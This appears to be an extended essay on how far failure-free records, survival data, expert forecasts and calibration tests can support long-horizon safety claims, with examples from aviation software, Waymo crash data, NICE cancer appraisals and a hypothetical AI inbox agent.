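Debugging has diminishing returns because frequent faults show up first. Suppose a program has one fault that causes a failure every 100 hours on average and another that causes one every 10,000 hours. Testers will probably find the first within a few hundred hours, and removing it cuts the failure rate by 0.01 per hour. Finding the second takes about 100 times as long and cuts the rate by only 0.0001. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

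Butler and Finelli extrapolated such a trend to the aviation target. In an earlier experiment, removing bugs from one small program reduced its chance of failure per input from 98% to 0.08%. They assumed each further repair would cut the rate by the same factor. The program would then reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

These calculations assume that every repair works. But a repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the program. They conclude that, for a safety-critical system, running the new version for a long time without a failure seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a repair.

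### How long a clean past lasts

Suppose a program has run for $t_0$ hours without a failure, and its failure rate λ is constant but unknown. If the observer initially considers every rate equally plausible, the clean record changes the probability density of λ to $t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}$. At a given rate, the chance of surviving t more hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Averaging over λ gives

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\; t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

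Littlewood and Strigini found that a program that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running as long again. This is in line with the 50% risk that a uniform prior gave the inbox agent. The chance of running ten times as long again is 9%. For the risk to be 1%, the program must already have run without failure for 99 times as long as the period ahead. To support a median time to failure of a billion hours, a program would need to run for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years on one machine.

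The Jeffreys prior is more favourable, but it makes the median future period without failure only three times as long as the past one, which closes little of a gap of several orders of magnitude.

Strong prior beliefs can support reliability claims that go far beyond the test data, but those claims then depend almost entirely on the beliefs. With the same kind of formula, an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours after a 1,000-hour failure-free test must have believed before the test that the median was 999,000 hours. A developer's track record rarely justifies such a belief. If all n earlier products met the target, and the observer began with no view of the developer's success rate, the chance that the next product also meets it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance that it does not is still one in twelve.

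Daniels and Tudor object that software does not have a constant failure rate. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and failed the next day. Running a million copies for an hour each in 2017 would not have revealed the fault, although this would count as a million hours of evidence under IEC 61508. If Daniels and Tudor are right, the calculations above are too optimistic.

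In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stood by the main conclusion of their 1993 paper. They said they had not set a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴, on what anyone can demonstrate, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the doubt then moved to whether the simulation and the program that checks its results are right. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was to fail on at most one demand in a billion, compared with one in ten million for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier. If Littlewood and Strigini rewrote the 1993 paper, they would put more emphasis on how confident an assessor can be in a claim, including the probability that the software has no faults.

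### Counting on repairs after release

Bishop argues that a modest demonstrated failure rate can be enough, because engineers repair software in service. Suppose that each time a fault causes a failure, they find and remove it with probability $p_{\text{fix}}$. The fault then causes $1/p_{\text{fix}}$ failures on average before it is gone. If the software has N dangerous faults and each failure leads to an accident with probability $p_{\text{acc}}$, the expected number of accidents over all time is at most

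$$\frac{N\,p_{\text{acc}}}{p_{\text{fix}}}.$$

In Bishop's aviation example, there is one dangerous fault, a 10% chance of removing it after each failure, and a 0.1% chance that a failure causes an accident, because pilots and backup systems usually cope. On average, the fleet has 10 failures and 0.01 accidents before the fault is removed. The chance of ever having an accident is at most the expected number of accidents, so F(∞) for accidents is at most 1%. This infinite-horizon bound does not depend on the software's failure rate if the airlines ground the fleet after each failure until the repair attempt is over.

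The bound depends on N, which cannot be learned from a clean record, and assumes that repairs never add faults. If the fleet keeps flying during a three-month repair, the expected number of accidents is 0.021. Bishop divides this by 16 million hours over five years of growing use and gets 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour, close to the aviation target. His own formula for the fleet's hours gives only about 7.9 million, which raises the rate to about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹. Without any repairs, the rate would be 10⁻⁷.

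These are averages over the life of the fleet. When the software is new, the accident rate in the example could be as high as 10⁻⁷ per hour, 100 times the target, so early passengers bear most of the risk. Bishop acknowledges that regulators do not accept this kind of argument. He suggests using it to support a claim that the software has no dangerous faults, in case that claim is wrong.

### Driverless miles and deaths

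The United States has about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they match this rate. By then, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles on their own. With no deaths, it would take 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than the human one. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the rate to within 20% from observed deaths would take about 8.8 billion miles.

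Google's project became Waymo, whose 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 almost equal RAND's minimum but do not settle the question. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance. A single death in Waymo's record would raise the mileage needed to about 435 million, and two would raise it to about 580 million. RAND's rate also covers all American roads, whereas Waymo's comparison covers city streets and excludes freeways. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles to detect a significant difference.

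Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the fleet added about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June. At that pace, 8.8 billion miles would take 44 years. Waymo needed a large commercial service to accumulate its miles, which bears out Kalra and Paddock's warning that developers could not drive this far before release.

### Which crashes the record settles

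The evidence is much stronger for less severe outcomes. After adjusting human crash rates for where its cars drive, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death (about 3 instead of an expected 58).

In a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body backed by American car insurers, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026, *Rise of the machines*) studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024. Waymo has to report minor scrapes that human drivers would ignore, so the researchers read the crash descriptions and kept only the crashes for which they judged a reasonable person would have called the police. The remaining 64 crashes gave a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%.

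The table compares the two analyses by crash type. A relative rate below 1 means that Waymo's crash rate was lower than the rate it is compared with, and an interval that includes 1 is consistent with no difference.

| Crash type | Relative rate, Teoh and colleagues (95% interval) | Injury crashes in Waymo's record: expected of humans / actual |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection or angle | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) | 404 / 15 |
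| Front-to-rear | 0.30 (0.19–0.47) | 169 / 88 |
| Pedestrian | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) | 93 / 7 |
| Cyclist | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) | 65 / 9 |
| Motorcyclist | 0.40 (0.06–2.81) | 43 / 8 |

The smaller study included only five crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, too few for conclusive results. Waymo's longer record shows clear reductions for all three groups, though only in the company's own analysis.

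Head-on crashes are still too rare to establish that Waymo has fewer of them than human drivers. Among crashes in which an airbag deployed, Waymo had 9 head-on collisions where human drivers would have had 13, a difference that could easily be chance. If the ratio stayed the same, it would take a little over three times the mileage to establish a reduction. Fatal crashes are rarer still. Teoh and colleagues found none, but human drivers would have had only about one at the rate in their data, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result.

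The injury figures are harder to interpret because nobody was in the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by about as much as injuries.

Other operators do not publish enough mileage data for these comparisons. IIHS counted 50 crashes serious enough to report to the police involving cars run by Cruise, a former competitor, but could not calculate a crash rate without the distance driven. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, the same month one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

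### New software and new cities

A failure rate describes a program working in a particular environment. Daniels and Tudor cite the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost because software that had worked on Ariane 4 could not handle the new rocket's flight path. Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody knows how to convert reliability measured in one environment into reliability in another.

For Waymo, each new city is such an environment. Clubic reports that the company operates in 15 American cities, while its safety record covers five areas. In Los Angeles, its cars had no serious-injury crashes in 67 million miles, compared with about ten expected for human drivers. They also had none in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two in the 8.6 million miles driven there. A fleet no safer than humans would therefore have had a 15% chance of having none. Teoh and colleagues caution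 that their results may not apply to future locations. They found a crash rate in Austin slightly above the human rate, but it was based on only two crashes.

Software updates raise the same problem. Waymo combines the miles driven by all versions of its software, because splitting them would reduce statistical power. This gives a fair account of the service's past, but the current version has driven only some of those miles. Suppose a company releases new software every month and its cars drive 17 million miles a month. After a month without deaths, an assessor who counted just the current version's miles could conclude only that the death rate is below about 18 per 100 million miles, 16 times the national average.

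Daniels and Tudor would restart the count after any change to the software unless the developer can justify keeping the earlier evidence. Waymo instead relies on its safety case to decide whether each new version is ready.

Assessors can also keep the old record and allow for the possibility that it no longer applies. Littlewood and Strigini suggest conservatively assuming that the system will fail whenever an assumption behind the evidence is false. If the old record supports a 1% bound on the risk of failure over some period, and the assessor is 98% sure that an update has not made the software less safe, the bound becomes 0.98 × 1% + 2%, or about 3%. No number of additional miles on the old version could bring the bound below 2%.

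British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s avoided the problem by never crediting safety-critical software with a failure probability below one in 10,000 demands, whatever its record. Plants that needed a lower risk had to add separate safety mechanisms. Littlewood and Strigini also recommend putting safety functions in small, separate subsystems, so that engineers can change the rest of the system without altering them. Likewise, the inbox agent's approval program could keep its operating record when the vendor replaces the language model, provided the new model does not send it kinds of requests it has never handled.

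## Short-run predictions checked against later outcomes

People who assess software rarely find out how accurate their extrapolations were, but cancer researchers sometimes do, because they may keep following the same patients for years after a health agency has acted on the first results.

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which treatments the health service should fund. It compares a drug's cost with the life it adds, so it needs average survival over a whole lifetime, which is the area under the survival curve. *Comparing current and emerging practice models for the extrapolation of survival data* reports that NICE's cancer appraisals had 2.9 years of evidence on average and extrapolated it to 25.2 years. Much of that evidence contains few observed deaths. *Extrapolating empirical long-term survival data* reports that in blood cancer trials,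 an average of 84% of patients were still censored when the first results came out.

### Curves that agree during the trial

An analyst first chooses a family of curves, commonly the exponential (constant-hazard), Weibull or log-logistic. The same three families appeared in the dispute over AI agents' time horizons. Of these, only the log-logistic allows a hazard that rises and then falls. The analyst then picks the parameter values that make the trial's data most probable. A death at time t contributes a factor of h(t)S(t) to that probability, where h(t) is the hazard per year and S(t) is the probability of surviving to time t. A patient still alive when observation stopped contributes a factor of S(t).

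Suppose a trial of 100 patients finds 60% alive after one year and 40% after two. A Weibull and a log-logistic curve can both pass exactly through these points. An exponential curve that passes through the second point gives 63% at one year. A trial of this size has a standard error of about 5 points, so it cannot rule out any of the three curves.

| Curve | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Mean survival over 40 years |
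|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 63% | 40% | 10% | 1% | 2.2 years |
| Weibull | 60% | 40% | 14% | 3% | 2.4 years |
| Log-logistic | 60% | 40% | 19% | 9% | 3.9 years |

The curves separate because each family assumes a different pattern for the later hazard. By year 10, the hazard is 0.46 per year on the exponential curve, 0.30 on the Weibull and 0.11 on the log-logistic, and the two-year record gives no basis for choosing among these values.

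Funding decisions can depend on the choice of survival model. *Extrapolation beyond the end of trials to estimate long term survival* (Latimer and Adler, 2022) describes NICE's appraisal of pembrolizumab for oesophageal cancer. The committee considered four survival models credible, and their estimates of the benefit ranged from 0.50 to 1.07 years of life in full health per patient. For tisagenlecleucel, a cell therapy for leukaemia, the estimated fraction of patients cured varied by 35 percentage points between models. NICE funded that drug provisionally while the trial collected more data.

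### The official guidance on choosing a curve

Latimer's (2011) guidance for NICE, *Survival Analysis for Economic Evaluations Alongside Clinical Trials*, recommends several ways to check a fitted survival curve against the trial data. One is to plot log(−log S) against log t, which gives a straight line if the Weibull curve is right and a line with slope 1 if the exponential is. Another is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. Latimer warns that these checks cover only the observed period, so the analyst must also justify the extrapolation using longer trials, disease registries, biology or the opinion of clinicians. A curve that fits the trial data but has no justified extrapolation, or the reverse, is probably unsuitable.

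*Flexible Methods for Survival Analysis* (Rutherford, Lambert and colleagues, 2020), a later document in the same series, illustrates the warning with simulated patients whose true survival was known. In one trial with three years of follow-up, the two models with the best AIC extrapolated worst. The Weibull model had the worst AIC and extrapolated best, though its predictions were still far from the truth. Every fitted hazard was falling when the trial ended and kept falling for decades, but the true hazard began to rise after about 12 years because the surviving patients were ageing. The models eventually predicted a lower death rate for cancer patients than for healthy people of the same age.

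Rutherford and colleagues therefore advise analysts to plot the extrapolated hazard next to the general population's death rate, and would have rejected all the curves in this example. Building the population's death rate into a model often reduced the error but did not remove it. In simulations where some patients were cured, flexible models of this kind still underestimated mean survival by about one to two years, against true means of 5 to 13 years. Where data are lacking, NICE's advisers now also have a procedure for eliciting experts' judgments about long-term survival, set out in *Expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes* (Oakley, Ren and colleagues, 2025).

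### Early trial results compared with later ones

Latimer and Adler note that agencies rarely check their extrapolations thoroughly. *A review and validation of overall survival extrapolation in health technology assessments* (2018) checked those in 11 NICE appraisals of cancer immunotherapies, ten of which had included survival data. Later publications extended those ten records by 18 months on average. The review compared the manufacturers' curves with the new data at the midpoint of each extension, on average nine months past the original record.

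Seven of the ten curves underestimated survival, by an average of 4.1 percentage points, and three overestimated it, by an average of 3.2. Because these errors partly cancel, the overall average was an underestimate of 1.9 points, but the typical error was nearly 4 points and the largest was 9.2. Some of the error came from noise in the original data. Even at the last point of the original record, which required no extrapolation, the trials' own survival estimates changed by as much as 9.6 points when more patients reached that point. The review judged that the extrapolations had done reasonably well, which is fair for nine months but is little evidence of how they will do over the following two decades.

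*Evaluation of survival extrapolation in immuno-oncology using multiple pre-planned data cuts* (Bullement, Willis and colleagues, 2020) tracked how prediction error changed as follow-up lengthened. It used a trial of avelumab in 88 patients with Merkel cell carcinoma, a rare skin cancer. The trial's researchers had analysed the data four times, when every surviving patient had been in the study for at least 12, 18, 24 and 36 months. Bullement and colleagues fitted curves to the data from each early analysis and compared their predictions for month 36 with the survival rate the trial later recorded, 32.1%.

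| Minimum follow-up | Error of the model with the best AIC | Range of errors across models |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | −10.2 points | −11.5 to −6.6 |
| 18 months | −8.7 points | −9.8 to −4.8 |
| 24 months | −2.0 points | −7.4 to −0.4 |

Every model underestimated survival at every early data cut, although the models fitted to the 12-month data were all within one point of observed survival at month 12. The hazard fell sharply in the second and third years, and the first cut contained too few late observations to show it. The most accurate model at that cut was a more flexible curve whose AIC was only 1.6 above the lowest. Bullement and colleagues argue that doctors' expectation of long-term survivors would have justified choosing it, but they made that argument after seeing the outcome, and even this model's estimate was 6.6 points too low.

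Longer follow-up improved the predictions less than the errors in percentage points suggest. Survival fell from 51.8% at month 12 to 32.1% at month 36, a total hazard of ln(51.8/32.1) = 0.48 over those two years. The model with the best AIC at 12 months implied 0.86, 1.8 times as much. At the 24-month cut, the best model overstated the hazard of the remaining year by a similar factor, but the error in survival was small because only about three patients died in that year.

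The direction of these errors depends on the horizon. Immunotherapy keeps some patients alive much longer than earlier treatments did, so curves fitted to the first year or two tended to underestimate survival in the third. Over a lifetime, however, the log-normal and log-logistic curves in Rutherford and colleagues' simulations often predicted too many very old survivors.

### Experts' forecasts over 25 years

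Human forecasters can use knowledge that curves do not contain, but Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, has noted that historical long-range forecasts are often too imprecise to assess. An exception is a set of forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored them in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*.

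The forecasters gave the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions secede. Tetlock and colleagues counted forecasters as experts if they had a professional background in the topic, which gave 15 experts on nuclear weapons and 9 on borders. They compared the forecasters' Brier scores with those of two baselines, one that always forecast no change and one that always forecast the share of cases in which change occurred, which nobody could have known in advance.

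| Topic and horizon | No change | Actual base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

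Part of the rise in scores at longer horizons comes from the uncertainty term, because more changes happen in 25 years than in 5. Dividing by the base-rate score removes most of this effect. On borders, the experts' score was about two thirds of the base-rate score at 5 and 10 years but almost nine tenths of it at 25, so they had lost most of their advantage. On nuclear weapons, their score was a third of the base-rate score at 10 years and half at 25, so they kept more of their advantage. Their lead over non-experts came mainly from resolution. Experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for non-experts.

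These results rest on little evidence. The nuclear changes involved only India, Pakistan and North Korea, with Pakistan and North Korea counted in both years. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they say they asked easy questions in a calm period. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a companion paper, also suggests that the questions may have been easy or the participants unusually good. Forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points and round down anything closer to zero than to 10%, so they could not give a probability like the inbox vendor's 1%. Of all their answers, 65% were zero.

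The forecasters also handled accumulating risk imperfectly. If the hazard is constant, a 20% risk over 5 years becomes 36% over 10 and 67% over 25. Most people who began with a forecast of 10% or more raised it by less than a constant hazard implies. Their 10-year and 25-year forecasts differed from the calculated ones by about 8 percentage points on average. Some may have had good reasons, since the hazard need not have been constant, but Tetlock and colleagues think people mostly stayed too close to their first number.

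The 1997 group also forecast the use of nuclear weapons in combat. The nuclear experts put the risk at 11% over 25 years and the others at 18%. None were used, so the experts scored better. But the two groups gave almost the same probabilities for 50 years (29% and 30%) and for 100 years (40% and 42%), so the experts' better score did not help anyone choose between the long-range forecasts. The true risk also can't be determined from one peaceful period. If it had been 5% a year, the chance of getting through 25 years without nuclear use would still have been 28%, and nuclear use early in the period would have reversed the ranking.

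### The existential risk tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. About half were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and the rest were mostly specialists in the threats. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion changed neither group's views much. The organisers hoped that accuracy on questions with early answers would show whose long-run forecasts deserved more trust.

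By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and that both did far better than a sample of the educated public. The correlations between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

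Short-run skill may still matter for long-run questions, because the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which leaves little for a correlation to detect. The relevant skill may also differ by subject. On four questions about AI progress, superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. For a gold-medal performance by an AI system at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which came in July 2025, superforecasters had given 2.3% and specialists 8.6%. These results somewhat favour the specialists on questions about AI, but one fast trend drove all four outcomes, so they are much weaker evidence than four independent tests would be. Both groups were also too optimistic about green hydrogen and the capture of carbon dioxide from the air.

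A more basic difficulty is that the early questions rewarded predicting that things would continue as before, which is useless for forecasting catastrophes. Individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that always predicted no change, or one that continued the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen and quantities that change slowly. Like the monitor that forecast zero failures, the no-change rule would have a perfect score on human extinction until extinction occurred. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had already described the field's problem as slow feedback and a lack of good proxies for long-run outcomes.

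Skill did carry over in Tetlock and colleagues' data, where the experts who forecast most accurately about nuclear weapons at 10 years also did so at 25. Those early and late questions differed only in their dates. The tournament compared short-run questions about benchmark scores and hydrogen prices with long-run questions about the end of civilisation. For an inbox agent, accuracy in forecasting failure by day 100 is therefore better evidence of accuracy in forecasting failure by day 200 than of accuracy about a new kind of failure possible only in a future version.

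### How large the errors were

Mathematically, the risk after the window could be anything from 0 to 100%. In the trials that researchers went back to check, forecasts were typically off by about 4 percentage points nine months past the end of the record, and by 7 to 12 points two years past a one-year record. The two-year errors were large relative to the hazard, which was misestimated by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9. A vendor whose two-year forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.9 could claim a 1% risk when the true risk was 1.9%, though the trial forecasts mostly erred on the side of caution.

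Errors were small when the extrapolation was short compared with the record and the record included the period after the hazard had changed. The manufacturer's curve for ipilimumab, a melanoma drug, started from a trial with up to 47 months of follow-up and still matched the data at six years. The review found the largest discrepancy in the one appraisal where the manufacturer had no survival data when it made its forecast. An analyst knows how long a record is, but needs later data or knowledge from outside the trial to tell whether the hazard has finished changing.

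Survival analysts also have an advantage over the inbox vendor. They know that F(∞) is 100%, because everyone dies, so they are uncertain only about the timing, and they know roughly from national statistics how the hazard rises with age. The vendor claims that F(∞) is at most 1% and has no table of lifetimes for similar agents. None of these checks tested a claim like the vendor's, since even the longest stopped after 25 years.

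## Common misreadings of a good calibration result

Suppose the inbox vendor publishes the following validation report, which is invented:

- "We ran the agent for 10,000 episodes, and it failed in 10 of them."
- "Our monitor's Brier score was 0.000999."
- "The monitor's reliability diagram lies on the diagonal."
- "This validates our 1% lifetime bound."

The first three statements can be true while the fourth is false.

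### The score and the diagram

The agent failed in 0.1% of episodes. The vendor's Brier score of 0.000999 is just the uncertainty term at that rate, which is what a constant forecast of 0.1% would score. A constant forecast of zero would have scored almost the same, 0.001.

A reliability diagram plots the observed failure rate against the forecast, so a calibrated monitor's points lie on the diagonal. This diagram can have only one point, because the monitor must have given every episode the same forecast. A calibrated monitor has no reliability error, so a score equal to the uncertainty term means its resolution is also zero. If the vendor chose the 0.1% forecast after counting the failures, the point was certain to lie on the diagonal. Even if the vendor chose it beforehand, ten failures in independent episodes are compatible with a true rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

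The vendor could fairly write, "A constant forecast of 0.1% per episode matched the failure rate to within a factor of about two. The monitor did not separate risky episodes from safe ones."

### From episodes to a lifetime

The 0.1% applies to one episode, but the 1% bound applies to a lifetime. With a constant hazard of 0.1% per episode, the accumulated risk passes 1% in the eleventh episode. The vendor may have missed this because 0.1% is far below 1%.

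The evidence about F(100) also depends on which agents failed, while the Brier score and the diagram do not. Suppose the record comes from 100 agents that each ran for a full lifetime of 100 episodes. If the ten failures happened in ten different agents, 10% of the agents failed. With a true F(100) of 1%, the chance of ten or more failed agents would be about one in 13 million, so the record refutes the bound. If one faulty agent caused all ten failures, only 1% of the agents failed, although the 95% upper limit on F(100) would still be 4.7%.

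Survival forecasts need a separate check at each horizon for the same reason. *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* describes a test that groups patients by predicted survival to a chosen day and compares predicted with observed deaths in each group. For patients with glioblastoma, a brain cancer, one model passed at 369.5 days (p = 0.74) and another failed (p < 0.001). The first model's pass applies only to that day, since a model can be calibrated at one time and not at another.

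### Bounds scored as forecasts, and forecasts used as bounds

If the true risk of failure in an episode is 0.1%, a correct upper bound of 1% gets an expected Brier score of 0.001080 when a buyer scores it as a forecast. Another vendor's claim that failure is impossible gets 0.001000. Lower Brier scores are better, so the buyer would rank the false claim above the true bound.

Calibration constrains only the average outcome among cases given the same forecast. *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks* (2023) calls this property moderate calibration. Individual risks can be higher or lower than the forecast, so it is a mistake to treat a calibrated forecast as an upper limit. If a monitor gives 1,000 deployments a 1% risk, and half have a true risk of 0.5% and half 1.5%, the monitor is calibrated but its forecast is too low for 500 deployments.

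The same 1% forecast would be calibrated if 900 deployments had no risk and 100 had a risk of 10%. It would then be too low for fewer deployments, but by a factor of ten. A good record supports the claim that deployments given a 1% forecast failed about 1% of the time, but not the claim that every deployment has a risk of 1% or less.

A test of a bound should count only errors in the dangerous direction. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) describes such tests for models that predict a range for some quantity. The one-sided test never rejects a model because its ranges are too wide, since only ranges that are too narrow endanger anyone who relies on them. The natural way to fix a rejected model is to widen every range until it passes, so passing does not show that the ranges are useful. A vendor could likewise pass any such test by claiming a bound of 100%.

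Under standards published by the Bank for International Settlements, a bank estimates a loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days. Supervisors then count how often the bank exceeded it in 250 days, and a bank with up to four breaches stays in the "green zone". If the days are independent, a bank with a true breach rate of 1% has an 11% chance of five or more breaches, while a bank with a true rate of 3% still has a 13% chance of staying in the green zone.

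The capital that banks must hold depends on risks over periods longer than a day, but BIS tests only the one-day figure. Trading portfolios change so much over several days that a comparison at the longer horizon "would probably not be a meaningful exercise". A green result supports the one-day bound, but the longer-horizon bound also depends on how the bank extended it.

To test a 1% lifetime bound, the vendor needs to run 299 independent agents, each for a whole lifetime, without a failure. If the vendor fixes the number of agents beforehand, the test can allow one failed agent among 473 or two among 628. No such test exists for an infinite lifetime.

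### Groups whose errors cancel

A point on the diagonal can combine two groups with opposite errors. Suppose the monitor forecast 0.1% for all of the vendor's episodes, half of which involved personal inboxes and half inboxes shared by several employees.

| Inboxes | Episodes | Expected failures | Actual failures | Observed rate | Risk over 100 episodes at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 5,000 | 5 | 1 | 0.02% | 2.0% |
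| Shared | 5,000 | 5 | 9 | 0.18% | 16.5% |
| All | 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 0.10% | 9.5% |

A company that buys the agent for shared inboxes would face nearly twice the risk that was forecast. The Brier score barely reflects this, because separate forecasts of 0.02% and 0.18% would have improved it only from 0.000999 to 0.000998.

If both kinds of inbox had the same risk, ten independent failures would split at least this unevenly about 2% of the time. That is fairly strong evidence of a real difference if the tester planned the comparison, but weak evidence if the tester tried fifty ways of dividing the record and reported the most striking one. *Is this model reliable for everyone?* (2023) offers a test that accounts for such a search. It checks whether any group's true risk exceeds the forecast by more than a chosen tolerance. The test keeps a running score for each of several candidate detectors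 of understated risk, and compares the highest score any of them reaches with a threshold that limits false alarms over the whole search.

The vendor can say that the forecast was calibrated "over the mix of inboxes tested". If shared inboxes later make up 90% of episodes, the same agent will fail in 0.164% of all episodes, and the forecast will be too low.

### Guarantees that hold on average

The vendor might instead offer a formal guarantee from conformal prediction. This method uses a calibration sample of past cases to construct a range that should contain the next outcome with a chosen probability. In the ordinary version, this probability is an average over all the calibration samples the tester might have drawn. A 98% guarantee could mean that the range contains the next outcome 100% of the time for nine samples out of ten and only 80% of the time for the tenth. A product uses one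 sample, and its users cannot tell whether its range is right 100% or 80% of the time.

Lee, Han and Chung (2026), in *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, measured the difference in simulated driving. A car follows a lead car without knowing how hard it will brake, so the following car's controller estimates a braking limit from 10,000 recorded accelerations. For the following car to stay safe for ten steps with a probability of at least 80%, the lead car may brake harder than this limit on no more than about 2.2% of steps.

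The ordinary version sets the limit so that about 2.2% of the sample exceeds it. The stricter version lowers that share to about 0.8%, so that at least 85% of calibration samples will give a controller that meets the goal. In 10,000 trials, each with a new sample, the ordinary version met the goal in 52.23% and the stricter version in 99.97%.

A result near one half is unsurprising, because a limit estimated from a finite sample is too lax about half the time. Each trial also lasted only 1,000 steps, so luck in individual runs probably caused more of the variation than luck in the samples. The stricter version was only a little more conservative, allowing for braking of 2.10 metres per second squared on average, compared with 1.56 for the ordinary version and 8 for a worst-case design.

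Lee and colleagues' guarantee is still narrow. It covers ten steps, or a tenth of a second, and assumes that the lead car's acceleration at each step is independent of the step before, which is not how drivers brake. Under this assumption, at least 85% of calibration samples give a controller that stays safe for ten steps with a probability of at least 80%.

The stricter kind of guarantee can mislead when the only outcomes are "safe" and "unsafe". *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) gives an example with two test runs. The method predicts "safe" for the next run unless both test runs fail, in which case it predicts "safe or unsafe", which is always right. For a target failure rate of 20%, the theorem guarantees that, at least 4% of the time, the two test runs will produce a prediction with at least an 80% chance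 of being right.

Suppose the true failure rate is 30%. Both test runs then fail 9% of the time, and the method gives an uninformative answer, which happens often enough to meet its guarantee. In the other 91% of cases, the method predicts "safe" and is right only 70% of the time. Anyone who takes "safe" to mean that the failure rate is at most 20% is wrong every time the method predicts it.

Coppola and Mazo argue that three published safety studies, including Vincent and colleagues' work on simulated robots, misinterpret the confidence level by leaving out cases where the conformal method gives an uninformative answer. They recommend exact binomial confidence intervals instead, which estimate the failure rate directly. The rule that 299 clean runs support a 1% limit comes from the binomial distribution, so their criticism doesn't apply to it. The conformal method can also serve as a valid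 test if the tester fixes the target and the threshold in advance and reports "no bound" whenever the answer is uninformative.

### Monitors that are valid at all times

The vendor may add that a monitor with a permanent statistical guarantee watches the agent. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitors of this kind for detecting unsafe behaviour in AI systems after release. Such a monitor usually bets repeatedly against the hypothesis that the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It starts with one unit of money and raises an alarm if it reaches 20 units. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever raises an alarm is at most 5% if the data are exchangeable.

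The monitor's 5% limit applies to false alarms, but a reader can easily mistake it for a limit on failures. If an agent has a 1% chance of failing each day, independently of other days, the order of its failures carries no information. The monitor then has at least a 95% chance of never raising an alarm, even though the agent fails about once every 100 days.

The limit on false alarms also disappears if the data are not exchangeable. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, attached such a monitor to a program that corrects forecasts as new data arrive, and ran it on five uncorrupted real data streams, including weather, road traffic and electricity use. The monitor raised an alarm in all 135 runs, where the textbook guarantee would allow about seven. On artificial exchangeable data, it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. Some of the alarms on real data may have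 been justified, since nobody knows whether the streams really changed. The monitor also restarts its bets after each alarm and uses a sliding window of past data, so it has no proven guarantee of its own.

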